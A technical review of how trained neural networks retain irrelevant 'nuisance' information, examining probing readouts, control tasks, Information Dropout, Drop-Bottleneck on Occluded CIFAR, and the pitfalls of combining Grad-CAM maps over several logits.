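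Mohamud and Brink also retrained earlier layers along with the output layer. Accuracy on the right digit improved with each additional layer retrained, especially at low β. Retraining more layers amounts to reading an earlier representation with a more powerful readout. Both changes should help, since by the data processing inequality an earlier layer holds at least as much information about the digit as a later one.

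However, training does not always retain nuisance information. The representation in the paper's simplest model is a single number, a weighted sum of the inputs, which leaves no spare unit to hold the nuisance. When the inputs relevant to the two tasks are uncorrelated, training gives the nuisance inputs a weight of zero, and a new output layer predicts the nuisance no better than guessing.

The same model shows how little correlation it takes to spoil an experiment. Suppose each task depends on the sum of k inputs, and every pair of inputs has correlation α > 0, within a task and across the two. The correlation between the two sums is

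αk / (1 − α + αk)

With α = 0.1, this is 0.1 for one input per task, 0.53 for ten and 0.92 for a hundred, so many weak correlations between pixels can add up to a strong correlation between tasks. That may be why a ResNet-18 that Mohamud and Brink trained to tell dogs from cats could also separate cattle from beds without retraining. Dogs and cattle probably appear outdoors more often than cats and beds do. On coffee versus bread, the network did slightly worse than chance until they retrained its output layer.

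### A dark half that a new output layer can read

Mohamud and Brink also computed integrated gradients for the convolutional networks, with a black image as the baseline. At β = 0, the original network's map was bright on the left digit and almost completely dark on the right. After they retrained the output layer, the map was bright on the right digit as well. At β = 1, the original network's map was bright on both digits, since either one reveals the label.

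They checked the pattern on 1,000 images from each dataset by averaging the scores over each half of the image. The histograms of left and right averages were separate for the original network (β = 0) and overlapped at β = 1. The cleanest comparison has handwritten digits on both sides, because black pixels score zero with this baseline. If the left half is a photograph and the right half is a handwritten digit on a black background, the right half will tend to have a low average regardless of the network.

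It may seem odd that a new output layer can read a digit from a network whose map is dark there, when all the layers below are the same. But the map describes one output. The logit for class c is a weighted sum of the hidden activations z, with weights w_c, so its derivative with respect to pixel i is

∂S_c/∂xᵢ = w_c · ∂z/∂xᵢ

The second factor measures how the pixel changes the representation, and the first determines which of those changes reach the logit. Suppose that brightening a pixel on the right changes two hidden units by 0.3 and −0.3. An output layer with weights (1, 1) adds these to zero, so the pixel is dark in its map. A new output layer with weights (1, −1) gets 0.6 from the same two units. If the changes cancel at every point on the path from the black image, the integrated gradient is zero too. Many changes to the last hidden layer can cancel in this way because it has far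 more units than there are logits. The dark right half of the map is evidence that the network hardly uses the right digit to name the left one, even though the readout's accuracy indicates that the right digit can still be read from z.

In the fully connected networks, too, the readability of the right digit did not track its use. With a random start, the map of the original network is bright on the right half even at β = 0, while with a zero start it is mostly dark there. Yet the right digit was about equally readable from both. The networks with a random start were between 0.1 and 1.7 percentage points worse at naming the left digit. Their output depended on the right digit, which counts as use, but the dependence seems only to have added noise.

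In the retrained layer's maps, scores on the left half overlapped with those on the right even at β = 0, so an output layer trained only to name the right digit still responded strongly to the left one. This is probably because a linear layer on frozen activations can't fully cancel the variation that the left digit causes. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) reproduces this kind of leakage in synthetic data. Its 256-dimensional representations are the sum of a target direction, a nuisance direction and noise. As the two directions moved closer together, the target readouts' sensitivity to a change in the nuisance alone rose by 0.83 to 0.87, while the ordinary readouts' ability to decode the target changed by at most 0.03. An accurate digit readout may therefore respond to much besides the digit, and a map of its logits can be bright in places unrelated to the digit.

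### Style in the leftover directions

In the two-unit network, the nuisance survived in a unit that the output did not use, but larger networks may not separate information so cleanly. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for separate representations of a picture's content and its artistic style. They rendered photographs in the style of various paintings and recorded the activations of Swin-Base, a pretrained vision network. They then trained a linear transformation of those activations so that pictures with the same content lay close together in one block of the new coordinates, and pictures with the same style lay close together in another.

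They tested the blocks by finding each picture's 99 nearest neighbours. When the transformation could only sort units into groups, the style block held 1.1 times as many same-style neighbours as the content block, so the two were barely separated. The ratio rose to 7.2 when the transformation could rotate the activations, and to 16.1 when it could be any invertible linear transformation. Style therefore occupied its own directions in the activations, spread across units that also encoded content. ResNets were an exception, with weak style retrieval from every block.

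Such a flexible transformation might create a separation that was not there. When Saha and colleagues retrained it with shuffled content and style labels, the ratios fell to about 1.

The most relevant result for nuisances comes from an experiment in which one block of dimensions was trained for exact content and another for the broader category, without style labels. The remaining dimensions were kept as a *residual* block. A picture's nearest neighbour in the residual block shared its style 19.4 percent of the time, compared with 14.1 percent in the content block and 15.2 percent in the category block. For the ten nearest neighbours, the retrieval scores were 44.9, 33.1 and 34.6 percent. No readout was trained for style, so a powerful classifier cannot have produced the result. But the margins are modest, and style was retrievable from all three blocks.

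A residual block can contain more than nuisance information. Saha and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, to report either the motion or the colour of a noisy signal, depending on a cue. The networks were right about 87 percent of the time on each task. Deleting the residual block cut accuracy to about 72 percent on both, so that block contained something the two tasks shared.

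### Untrained networks and control tasks

Comparing a readout's score with the two baselines Belinkov recommends, an untrained network and the raw input, can change how the score is interpreted. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) studied a network that designs molecules. Linear readouts predicted how drug-like a molecule was with a score of 0.586 from the trained network and 0.581 from the same architecture with random weights. The untrained network's score was within 0.036 of the trained network's on every property tested. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026), remainders that might have looked like learned arithmetic were readable from both an untrained network and the raw digits of the number. But a target that combined several digit positions became more readable with training.

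These baselines matter most for claims that a network has *learned* something, and less for claims that it has retained a nuisance. If a pasted digit is as readable from the untrained network as from the trained one, training did not put it there, but the trained network has still retained it. Comparing the two scores is useful because a drop after training means that the digit became harder to read, and a rise would need an explanation.

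In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a readout learns by itself. They studied ELMo, a language model that represents each word based on its sentence, and trained readouts to predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb. For the *control task*, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared. Because these labels don't reflect grammar, a readout has to memorise them word by word. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

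| Representation | Readout | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ELMo, first layer | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, first layer | hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, first layer | hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, second layer | linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer | linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

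The large readout scored 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real task and 21.6 points higher on the control task. Readouts on ELMo's second layer are barely more accurate than those on an untrained layer, but their higher selectivity suggests that they depend less on recognising individual words.

The amount of data used to train the readout also affects the result. Hewitt and Liang found that part-of-speech readouts were more selective when trained on fewer sentences. They cite earlier work by Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman in which untrained networks almost matched trained ones when the readout had plenty of data, but did clearly worse when it had little. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, was the most popular way of constraining readouts, but it did not reliably make them more selective.

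Pimentel and colleagues object that the labels in control tasks don't resemble language. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a method that scored 74.48 percent on a control task, even though other tests in the paper suggested it was the least prone to learning tasks by itself. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the readout. A representation that makes word identity easy to read also makes memorising easier.

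Still, requiring a minimum selectivity can change a conclusion. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested whether two-layer readouts could extract the answers to simple tasks from language models. Without this requirement, it would have wrongly counted an object-colour task as decodable in all six models.

Control tasks do not transfer well to images of a digit pasted on a photograph. Words recur, so a readout can memorise a random label for "love" and use it again. A new picture has no memorised label, so testing on new pictures already exposes this kind of memorisation. Such testing does not expose a readout that has learned to recognise digits from activations that are little more than a copy of the picture. Comparing it with the same readout trained on the raw picture is more informative for that purpose.

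### Properties that a network encodes but does not need

A readout can pass all these checks and still recover something irrelevant to the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained one network on data in which every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer, and a second on the same amount of ordinary data. They then trained readouts on both networks to tell past from present tense, with chance at 50 percent. In one typical architecture, the readout scored 82.8 percent on the first network and 82.9 percent on the second.

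Much of this came from *word embeddings*, the input vectors for individual words, which had already been trained on other text. When the networks started with random embeddings instead, the scores fell to 63.1 and 63.8 percent, still above chance and nearly equal.

This experiment is limited as a test of nuisances because tense never varied in the restricted training set, so nothing in training could have taught the network to discard it. Ravichander and colleagues' synthetic experiment avoids this problem. The network had to judge whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b, and a random half of the strings also contained a c somewhere after the first letter. The c varied throughout training and was irrelevant to the answer, but a readout could still detect it well above chance. When they reduced the hidden layer from 600 units to as few as 10, accuracy on the main task held steady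 while the readout became less accurate at detecting the c. This fits the idea that networks retain nuisances when they have spare capacity. Larger readouts were not consistently better at detecting the c.

The information a representation needs also depends on the loss. *Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives the example of two inputs whose probabilities of belonging to a class are 0.55 and 0.95. A system scored only on right and wrong answers can treat them alike, since the best answer is the same for both. Cross-entropy rewards accurate probabilities, so the representation has to distinguish the two inputs. A digit pasted over a ship may hide part of the ship and make the class less certain. Training with cross-entropy then favors encoding how much of the ship is hidden. An 8 usually covers more than a 1, so a readout could beat chance on the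 digit from this information alone, though probably not by much.

### What success and failure establish

When a readout beats chance on fresh examples, by more than luck would explain, the property is present in the representation and readable by that kind of readout. If its labels were independent of the primary labels, the score also cannot come from information about the primary label alone. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, proves that the network need not use the property, with a construction that works for any network. Take a representation h(x) with output layer c, append any other function of the input, q(x), and let the new output layer ignore it:

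h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)),  c′(u, v) = c(u)

The predictions are identical for every input, but a readout can now recover q(x) perfectly. The construction also works in reverse. Therefore, no measurement of accuracy on the primary task can reveal whether the representation contains a nuisance.

A successful readout doesn't show which direction holds the information the network uses. Saha and colleagues found a single direction in their motion-and-colour networks that predicted the strength of the motion with an R² of 0.77. Deleting it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Deleting the larger block they had trained for motion cut accuracy on the motion task from 87 to 51 percent, about chance, while accuracy on colour fell only to 84 percent.

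*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains one way a readout can point in the wrong direction. Ordinary least squares gives each uncorrelated direction a weight equal to its covariance with the target divided by its own variance. Suppose the direction the network uses has variance 1 and covariance 0.8, and an unused one has variance 0.0001 and, through sampling noise, covariance 0.0005. The weights are 0.8 and 5, so the readout points mostly along the unused direction. This barely harms its predictions, because that direction varies so little. Ridge regression penalises large weights, which in effect adds a constant to each variance. With a constant of 0.01, the weights become 0.79 and 0.05. The paper found that ridge readouts mostly pointed along directions that affected the output, provided the experimenters chose the penalty by intervening on the network and not by decoding accuracy.

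Sevetlidis's paper on Bayes-sufficient representations lists four reasons a readout can fail: the property is absent, the readout is too weak, there are too few examples, or training went wrong. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* describes a nonlinear readout that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear ones in several languages, so the linear readouts had missed some of that structure. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) makes a similar point about blanking out nuisance inputs after training. If the network still fails at its task, the information it needed may be in the representation, and a different readout might recover it.

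Ravichander and colleagues nevertheless suggest that a negative result can mean more than a positive one, and for the last hidden layer this is true in a specific sense. If an experimenter pastes digits into pictures at random, and a well-trained linear readout with ample data predicts the digit with no lower cross-entropy than guessing, then the digit has no average effect on any logit. Each logit is a weighted sum of the activations, so if the average ship logit were higher for pictures with a 7 than for the rest, a linear readout could use the same weights to predict the digit better than guessing. The digit could still raise the ship logit in some pictures and lower it equally in others. To detect this, the experimenter has to change the digit in individual pictures and compare the outputs.

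## A map combined over all nuisance outputs: the Occluded CIFAR experiment

A readout's accuracy on the digit does not show which part of the picture the readout relies on. On Occluded CIFAR, Kim and colleagues measured how often a nuisance head misclassified the pasted digit, then computed an attribution map for each of the head's ten logits and merged the ten maps into one. They wanted to show that Drop-Bottleneck, their method for discarding irrelevant features, works. But they also drew the map for a network trained without it, so half of their figure shows the nuisance information that ordinary training retains.

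### Occluded CIFAR and Information Dropout

Achille and Soatto made the dataset by pasting handwritten MNIST digits over 32-by-32-pixel photographs from CIFAR-10. Occlusion is common in real photographs, and it is harder to handle in theory than rotation. A rotation can be reversed, so a representation can ignore the angle and keep everything else, but a pasted digit permanently removes the pixels underneath. Since some loss is unavoidable, it is sensible to require only that the representation stay sufficient for the label.

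They used the dataset to test Information Dropout, a training method that multiplies activations by random noise and learns how much noise to apply. An activation f(x) becomes

z = ε · f(x), with log ε drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation α(x)

The network computes α from the picture, so the noise can differ from unit to unit and from picture to picture. The loss is the cross-entropy plus β times a penalty on the information that gets through the noise. For a ReLU unit with a positive activation, the penalty is −log α(x) plus a constant, so halving the noise adds one bit. If a unit helps identify the object, the reduction in cross-entropy can offset this penalty, but a unit that responds only to the digit doesn't reduce the cross-entropy, so training increases its noise. Ordinary dropout is the special case in which the noise takes only two values, one of them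 zero.

A small example in the paper shows how added noise can separate the wanted variable from the nuisance. The input is a rotated mixture of two independent Gaussian variables, plus measurement noise, and the task is to recover one of the variables. Under cross-entropy alone, every rotation of the representation is equally good, including those that spread the wanted variable over both coordinates. With noise on each coordinate and a small enough β, the best representation puts the wanted variable in one coordinate and the nuisance in the other. As β approaches zero, the noise on the nuisance coordinate grows without limit, while the noise on the other shrinks to zero. The two-unit network described earlier had no such pressure, and its spare unit kept the nuisance.

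On Occluded CIFAR, Achille and Soatto's secondary network got worse at naming the digit as β grew, as the theory predicts. (They also mapped how much information each part of a picture sends through the noise, which requires no digit labels.)

### Drop-Bottleneck

Drop-Bottleneck replaces graded noise with a gate that either passes a feature or sets it to zero. Call the d activations that enter the gate h₁ to h_d. During training, the gate outputs

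zᵢ = b · gᵢ · hᵢ

where gᵢ is 0 with probability pᵢ and 1 otherwise. The factor b = d/(d − Σpₖ) keeps the overall scale steady. Training learns one drop probability pᵢ for each feature, and unlike the noise in Information Dropout, it is the same for every picture.

The penalty on information is

β Σ H(hᵢ)(1 − pᵢ)

This formula makes two simplifications. First, it adds up the information feature by feature, which counts information shared by several features more than once, so the sum is an upper bound on what z holds about h. Second, Kim and colleagues reason that each feature is blocked with probability pᵢ and otherwise passes through whole, which gives H(hᵢ)(1 − pᵢ) on average. That is not quite right for ReLU features, which are often zero even when the gate doesn't block them. If a feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability and pᵢ is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 bits, but the exact figure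 is 0.31. The formula still pushes in the right direction when used as a penalty.

They estimate each entropy by sorting the feature's values into 32 bins. The penalty adjusts only the drop probabilities, so only the prediction loss updates the extractor's weights. Because a random switch has no useful derivative, they use a smooth approximation of it during training.

Dropping a feature that carries information only about the digit leaves the cross-entropy unchanged, so for any β above zero the loss falls as the feature's drop probability rises. A feature that carries information about the object is kept if dropping it would raise the cross-entropy by more than it would reduce the penalty. An exact copy of a useful feature can also be dropped without raising the cross-entropy.

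After training, a fixed gate can replace the random one. It keeps every feature with a drop probability below 0.5 and zeroes the rest. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues illustrate this with five features whose drop probabilities are 0.1, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.8. The fixed gate keeps the first and fourth and multiplies them by 5/2.

Because the gate works feature by feature, it can remove a nuisance cleanly only if the nuisance is encoded in separate features. Saha and colleagues found artistic style in directions spread across many units that also encoded content, so dropping units could not have separated the two. Drop-Bottleneck therefore depends on the extractor learning, alongside the gate, to put relevant and irrelevant information in different features. This seems to happen to some extent, since a network with the fixed gate kept at least 75 percent accuracy on ImageNet with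 only 8 of its 1,024 features.

Kim and colleagues designed the method for agents facing the noisy-TV problem, and it helped these agents most when the nuisance was worst. In randomly generated mazes with very rare rewards, they filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a television. When the television showed new random noise at every step, the gate raised the average reward from 11.7 to 29.1. Without the television, the gate raised it from 33.0 to 42.7.

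### The error curves

For Occluded CIFAR, Kim and colleagues adapted Achille and Soatto's network. The adapted network has six convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of d units (they tried d = 32, 64 and 128), the gate, and an output layer of ten logits. They included the penalty in the first phase of the two-phase test and froze both the gate and the extractor in the second. The nuisance head is a linear readout of the gated features.

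They ran the same test on the Variational Information Bottleneck (VIB), a widely used method that learns a mean and a spread for each feature and passes on a random draw. For both methods, they trained one digit readout on the random features and another on a fixed version, which for VIB is the most probable value of each feature.

As β rose from its smallest value to about 0.1/d, the digit error of the readouts on random features climbed to around 90 percent, no better than guessing, while the object error barely changed. Beyond that point, stronger compression raised the object error as well. Both methods therefore have a range of β in which training discards readable information about the digit with almost no loss of accuracy on the primary task.

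The two methods gave different results once the randomness was removed. With Drop-Bottleneck, the digit error on fixed features followed the error on random ones wherever compression was active, and the two curves got closer as β increased. With VIB, the two errors differed widely, and the object error began to rise before the digit error on fixed features reached its ceiling. VIB had apparently hidden much of the digit under noise, as in the two-unit network, so the digit could still be predicted from the most probable feature values. With Drop-Bottleneck, a feature that the fixed gate sets to zero carries no information about the digit.

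The slides show roughly how readable the digit was before compression took effect. The labels on the digit-error axis run from 80 to 90 percent for the two narrower networks and from 60 to 90 percent for the widest. If the curves stay within those labels, a linear readout identified the digit correctly at most about 40 percent of the time even under the weakest penalty, and at most about 20 percent with 32 or 64 features. That is well above guessing, but far from reliable. The difference between widths also fits the finding by Ravichander and colleagues that narrower layers retained less of an irrelevant letter.

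Kim and colleagues used a network with β = 5.623/d for their maps, although they put the end of the harmless range at 0.1/d, which is 56 times lower. The higher value is probably not a misprint, because it falls within the plots' β·d axis, labelled from 10⁻⁴ to 10², and 5.623 is 10 to the power 0.75, a natural step on a logarithmic grid. They say that this setting enforces strong compression while the primary error stays "not high", but they give no figure. The network behind the compressed maps may therefore have lost some accuracy on objects too, in which case a dark map would partly reflect the loss of useful features.

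An error of 90 percent means that a linear readout fails to recover the digit from z. Information held only in the dropped features is gone from z, but the remaining features could still encode the digit in a form that such a readout misses.

Occluded CIFAR is also a favourable case for a bottleneck, because the random digits do not help predict the object. Jeong, Yu and colleagues warn in *Learning Robust Representations via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck* that when training data are limited, the bottleneck objective may not stop a representation from relying on shortcuts that exist only in the training set. An example would be a 7 appearing on most of the training images of ships.

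### Grad-CAM, step by step

Kim and colleagues used Grad-CAM to see which parts of the image the digit readout relied on. *Grad-CAM* (2016) describes the method as a generalisation of class activation mapping to any convolutional classifier, without architectural changes or retraining, so it suits a frozen extractor. The computation has five steps.

1. Run the picture through the network and store the activations of one convolutional layer. Write Aᵏ(u) for the activation of channel k at position u.
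2. Choose a logit S_c and compute its derivative with respect to every one of those activations.
3. Average the derivatives of each channel over all N positions, which gives the channel one weight for this logit:

   wₖ = (1/N) Σ_u ∂S_c/∂Aᵏ(u)

4. At each position, add up the channels multiplied by their weights, and replace negative totals with zero:

   M_c(u) = max(0, Σₖ wₖ Aᵏ(u))

5. Enlarge the result to the size of the picture.

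Kim and colleagues applied this to the last convolutional layer, which has 192 channels. Two of the six layers halve the width and height, so, assuming the usual padding, the map is an 8×8 grid stretched over a 32×32-pixel picture. Tracing the filters back through the layers shows that each cell responds to a 19×19-pixel square, about a third of the picture, and not just the patch it covers. A cell beside the digit can therefore respond to the digit, so the map cannot show individual strokes.

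Averaging the derivatives in step 3 also discards information about position. In the original class activation mapping, the classifier receives only each channel's average over the picture, so the derivative is the same at every position. Here the next layer is fully connected and can weight the same channel differently at different positions. Suppose a channel detects vertical strokes, and the derivative of the "7" logit with respect to that channel is +1 in the right half of the picture and −1 in the left half. The average is zero, so the channel contributes nothing to the map, even though moving a stroke from left to right would raise the logit.

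### The maximum over ten logits

For the primary task, Kim and colleagues mapped only the logit of the correct object. For the nuisance task they computed a map for each of the ten digit logits and took the largest value at each pixel:

M(u) = max over c of M_c(u)

They wanted to capture most of the features that the readout had learned to use from training on digits, and the map for the correct digit alone would miss some of them. A readout can favour "7" by raising the logit for "7" or by lowering the others, and the strokes that lower the logit for "7" in one picture may raise the logit for "1" in the same place. The case for using every digit's map is stronger when the readout is wrong more often than right, since there is then no particular reason to expect the correct digit's logit to show what the readout responds to.

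A toy version with three places, two channels and three logits illustrates the rule. Channel 1 responds mainly to the object and channel 2 to the digit.

| | Object | Digit | Background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Channel 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Channel 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Logit A, weights (0.5, −0.5) | 2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Logit B, weights (−0.5, 1) | −2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Logit C, weights (0.2, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
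| Maximum | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |

The digit is brightest, with 55 percent of the total. If each logit is the sum of its row, as in a network that adds up the channels over all places, the logits are 0.5, 1.5 and 1.4, and the probabilities are about 0.16, 0.44 and 0.40.

Adding 1 to every logit's weight on channel 1 raises each logit by 5, the sum of channel 1 over the three places. The readout's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so they stay the same for this picture and every other. But the maximum map becomes (6, 3, 1.5). The object is now twice as bright as the digit, whose share has fallen to 29 percent.

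Training does not rule this out. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the output weights of class c is (q_c − t_c)z, where q_c is the predicted probability and t_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The q's and the t's each sum to 1 over the classes, so these derivatives sum to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the part of the weights shared by all ten logits at its random initial value. Kim and colleagues used Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so the shared part can drift in their network, but the loss still does not control it.

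In the extreme case, a readout can have a bright map even though its output carries no information about the picture. If all three logits have the weights (1, 0), every picture gets probabilities of one third each, but the maximum map is still (4, 0, 1).

Other ways of combining the maps have the same weakness, and some have it worse:

| Rule | Original weights | After adding 1 on channel 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
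| Maximum | (2, 3, 0.5) | (6, 3, 1.5) |
| Sum, keeping negative values | (0.8, 1.8, 0.8) | (12.8, 1.8, 3.8) |
| Sum, with negatives set to zero | (2.8, 3.3, 0.8) | (12.8, 3.3, 3.8) |
| Sum of absolute values | (4.8, 4.8, 0.8) | (12.8, 4.8, 3.8) |
| Maximum, each map divided by its own peak | (1, 1, 0.38) | (1, 1, 0.5) |
| Maximum, mean logit subtracted first | (1.73, 2.4, 0.23) | (1.73, 2.4, 0.23) |

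The plain sum is the worst choice. It equals the map of all the logits added together, and that total can change without affecting any probability, so the sum shows only the part of the weights that does not affect the predictions. Summing the absolute values counts evidence both for and against a digit, which makes sense for a map of everything the readout uses. In the example, it gives the object and the digit equal values. Taking the maximum of the absolute values instead would give the same two maps here as the ordinary maximum.

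Rescaling each map before combining them also hides how strong the maps were relative to each other. Many Grad-CAM programs rescale every map to run from 0 to 1, which is harmless when showing the map for one logit. With ten logits, the brightest spot in each map becomes 1, however faint it was originally, and taking the maximum keeps all ten spots. In the example, the object and the digit both end up with a value of 1. Kim and colleagues do not say how they scaled their maps, or whether they did so before or after combining them.

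Subtracting the average of all the logits from each one before computing its map solves the problem of shared weights, because the shared part cancels. The last row of the table is then the same in both columns. The centred scores at each place add up to zero, so their maximum is never negative. A readout whose logits are always equal correctly gets a map that is dark everywhere.

### The two panels

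The figure compares two networks with d = 128, one without Drop-Bottleneck and one with the fixed gate at β = 5.623/d. For a few test pictures, each panel shows the picture, the map for the correct object and the combined map for the ten digits.

Without Drop-Bottleneck, the combined map is bright over a large part of most pictures, including the digit. Kim and colleagues infer that the extractor preserves many nuisance features. With Drop-Bottleneck, a much smaller area is bright, and they conclude that the extractor has learned to discard those features, leaving the nuisance head with little to learn from.

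The brightness outside the digit is unexpected. Because the digits are random, the uncovered parts of the photograph carry no information about which digit it is. They can still help someone read it, since knowing what the ship looks like makes it easier to tell a stroke from a mast. But there are more ordinary explanations. Each cell of the map draws on a wide area of the image, the shared weights can make the object appear bright, and a linear readout trained on one property often responds to others, as Mohamud and Brink's maps of retrained output layers showed.

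Taking the maximum also lights up more of the picture. If each of ten maps lit up a random fifth of the picture, independently of the others, their maximum would light up about 89 percent of it (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A combined digit map should therefore look fuller than the map of one object logit, even if the readout relies on no more of the picture, so it is unsafe to compare the two maps within a panel. Comparing the digit maps between the two panels is fairer because both were combined in the same way.

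The maps agree with the error curves, but on their own they are weak evidence that either network kept or lost the digit. Kim and colleagues give no score for the maps, such as the share of brightness that falls on the digit, although the makers of such a dataset know where they pasted it. They also don't show maps from several nuisance heads with different starting weights, which would show how much of the pattern comes from the representation and how much from one particular head. In experiments on masked networks, Grad-CAM has also highlighted regions that the network could not see.

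### A dark map and a full layer

The map with Drop-Bottleneck has a further limitation, which comes from where the gate sits. Grad-CAM shows the last convolutional layer, but the nuisance head reads features that have passed through the fully connected layer and then the gate. Write v_m for the weight that a digit logit gives to feature m. By the chain rule, the derivative that Grad-CAM averages is

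∂S/∂Aᵏ(u) = Σ_m v_m · g_m · ∂h_m/∂Aᵏ(u)

The fixed gate makes g_m zero for every dropped feature, so anything that reaches the head only through those features contributes nothing to the map. For example, a convolutional channel might detect the strokes of a 7 and feed a single feature. If the gate drops that feature, the channel's weight in every digit map is zero, and the map is dark over the 7 even though the channel still fires there.

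This is plausible. The penalty changes the drop probabilities but doesn't act directly on the convolutional weights. Once the gate has nearly closed on a feature, the prediction loss has little further effect on the weights that feed it, so they can stay as they were, like those of the spare unit in the two-unit network. The convolutional layer is also large enough to encode the digit. With the usual padding, it holds 8 × 8 × 192 = 12,288 numbers, compared with 3,072 in the picture and at most 128 after the gate.

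Kim and colleagues count the gate as part of the extractor, so this objection does not undermine their claim that the extractor's output contains less information about the digit. It would undermine a similar claim about the layer shown in the map, which comes before the gate. Testing whether that layer still contains information about the digit would require training a readout directly on it.

### What the map adds

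The error curves already measure how well a linear readout can identify the digit, over the whole test set and for many values of β. The map can add which parts of the image the readout responds to. A readout with 60 percent error might respond to the digit's strokes, or to features of the object that vary from picture to picture and only interfere with identifying the digit, and the error rate would be the same in both cases.

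On Occluded CIFAR, the experimenters already know where in the image the digit's information is, so location serves mainly as a check on the map. The map would be more useful when the location is unknown. For example, if a readout can recover age from a face-recognition network's representation, a reliable map could help show whether the readout relies on the skin, the hair or the lighting of old photographs. This would still require faces labelled with ages, to train the nuisance head whose logits the map uses.

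## Maps of a whole representation without nuisance labels

A nuisance head needs labels, so someone has to decide in advance which nuisance to look for. That is easy on Occluded CIFAR, but nobody could list and label everything a face-recognition network's representation might hold besides identity. Some methods therefore map which parts of a picture affect the representation as a whole. Others generate new pictures with nearly the same representation as the original, so that people can see how the pictures differ.

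### Information that gets through the noise

Networks trained with Information Dropout come with such a map, because the training penalty already estimates how much information each unit lets through. Achille and Soatto summed this penalty over all the channels k at each location u in a layer:

M(u) = Σₖ KL(p(zₖ(u)|x) ‖ q)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here p is the distribution of a unit's noisy output for this picture, and q is a reference distribution that is the same for every picture. Halving the noise level α of an active ReLU unit adds one bit, so halving it in 32 active channels at the same location adds 32 bits.

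In Cluttered MNIST, each picture is 96 pixels square and contains 21 distractors and one handwritten digit, which the network learns to name. With a small β, the maps of these pictures showed both the digit and the distractors, even though the distractors are easy to ignore. As β grew, the distractors faded, but only in layers whose filters covered enough of the picture to tell a distractor from a digit. With a strong enough penalty, the map alone was enough to locate the digit.

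A dark area in these maps can still carry information. The penalty is known only up to a constant, and Achille and Soatto capped α at 0.7 because larger values hurt performance on new data, so even the noisiest unit transmits something. Multiplying a zero activation by noise also leaves it at zero, so the next layer still receives the exact pattern of which units are on. The maps require a network trained with this kind of noise, so they cannot show what a network trained without it has kept.

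### Attributing an inner product

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, describe a method that works on any trained network. They start with classifiers, where the usual practice is to show the map for one class and ignore the rest. Kim and colleagues took the maximum over ten logit maps. Crabbé and van der Schaar suggest weighting each class's map by the probability of that class:

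bᵢ(x) = Σⱼ pⱼ(x) · aᵢ(pⱼ, x)

where aᵢ(pⱼ, x) is the attribution of pixel i for the probability pⱼ. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so it cannot distort this map as it distorts the maximum.

Computing a separate map for each of a thousand classes would be slow. This is unnecessary with a *linear* attribution method, such as integrated gradients, because the map of a sum of functions is the sum of their maps. The weighted sum of the class maps is therefore the map of a single function, Σⱼ pⱼ(x) pⱼ(x̃), in which x̃ varies and x stays fixed.

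A representation has no class probabilities, so Crabbé and van der Schaar use the activations themselves as weights. The function becomes the inner product of the representation of x with the representation of a varied input x̃:

g(x̃) = Σⱼ fⱼ(x) fⱼ(x̃) = ⟨f(x), f(x̃)⟩

The *label-free importance* of pixel i is its attribution for g at x̃ = x. If the attribution method is complete, as integrated gradients is, the scores add up to g(x) minus the value of g at the baseline x′:

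Σᵢ bᵢ = ⟨f(x), f(x)⟩ − ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩ = ‖f(x)‖² − ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩

So the map divides up the squared length of the representation, minus a constant. Rotating or reflecting the activations does not change the map, because it preserves inner products. This is sensible because the individual axes of a representation usually have no meaning.

To check the scores, Crabbé and van der Schaar trained three encoders without labels, on handwritten digits, heartbeat recordings and CIFAR-10 photographs. They replaced the highest-scoring parts of each input with baseline values and measured how far the representation moved. It moved much further than when they replaced random parts, and the integrated-gradients version of the method did best on all three encoders. But the check measures distance in the representation, and the method divides the representation's length among the parts of the input, so both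 favour whatever produces large activations.

They also compared a digit classifier with three *autoencoders*, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. One autoencoder copied digits, one removed noise from them, and one filled in missing parts. The correlation between the maps of any two networks was between 0.31 and 0.44, and the classifier's maps resembled the autoencoders' maps about as much as those resembled each other. A classifier needs only the digit's identity, while an autoencoder also has to reproduce its slant and thickness. The same strokes show all three properties, so a map of pixels cannot separate them.

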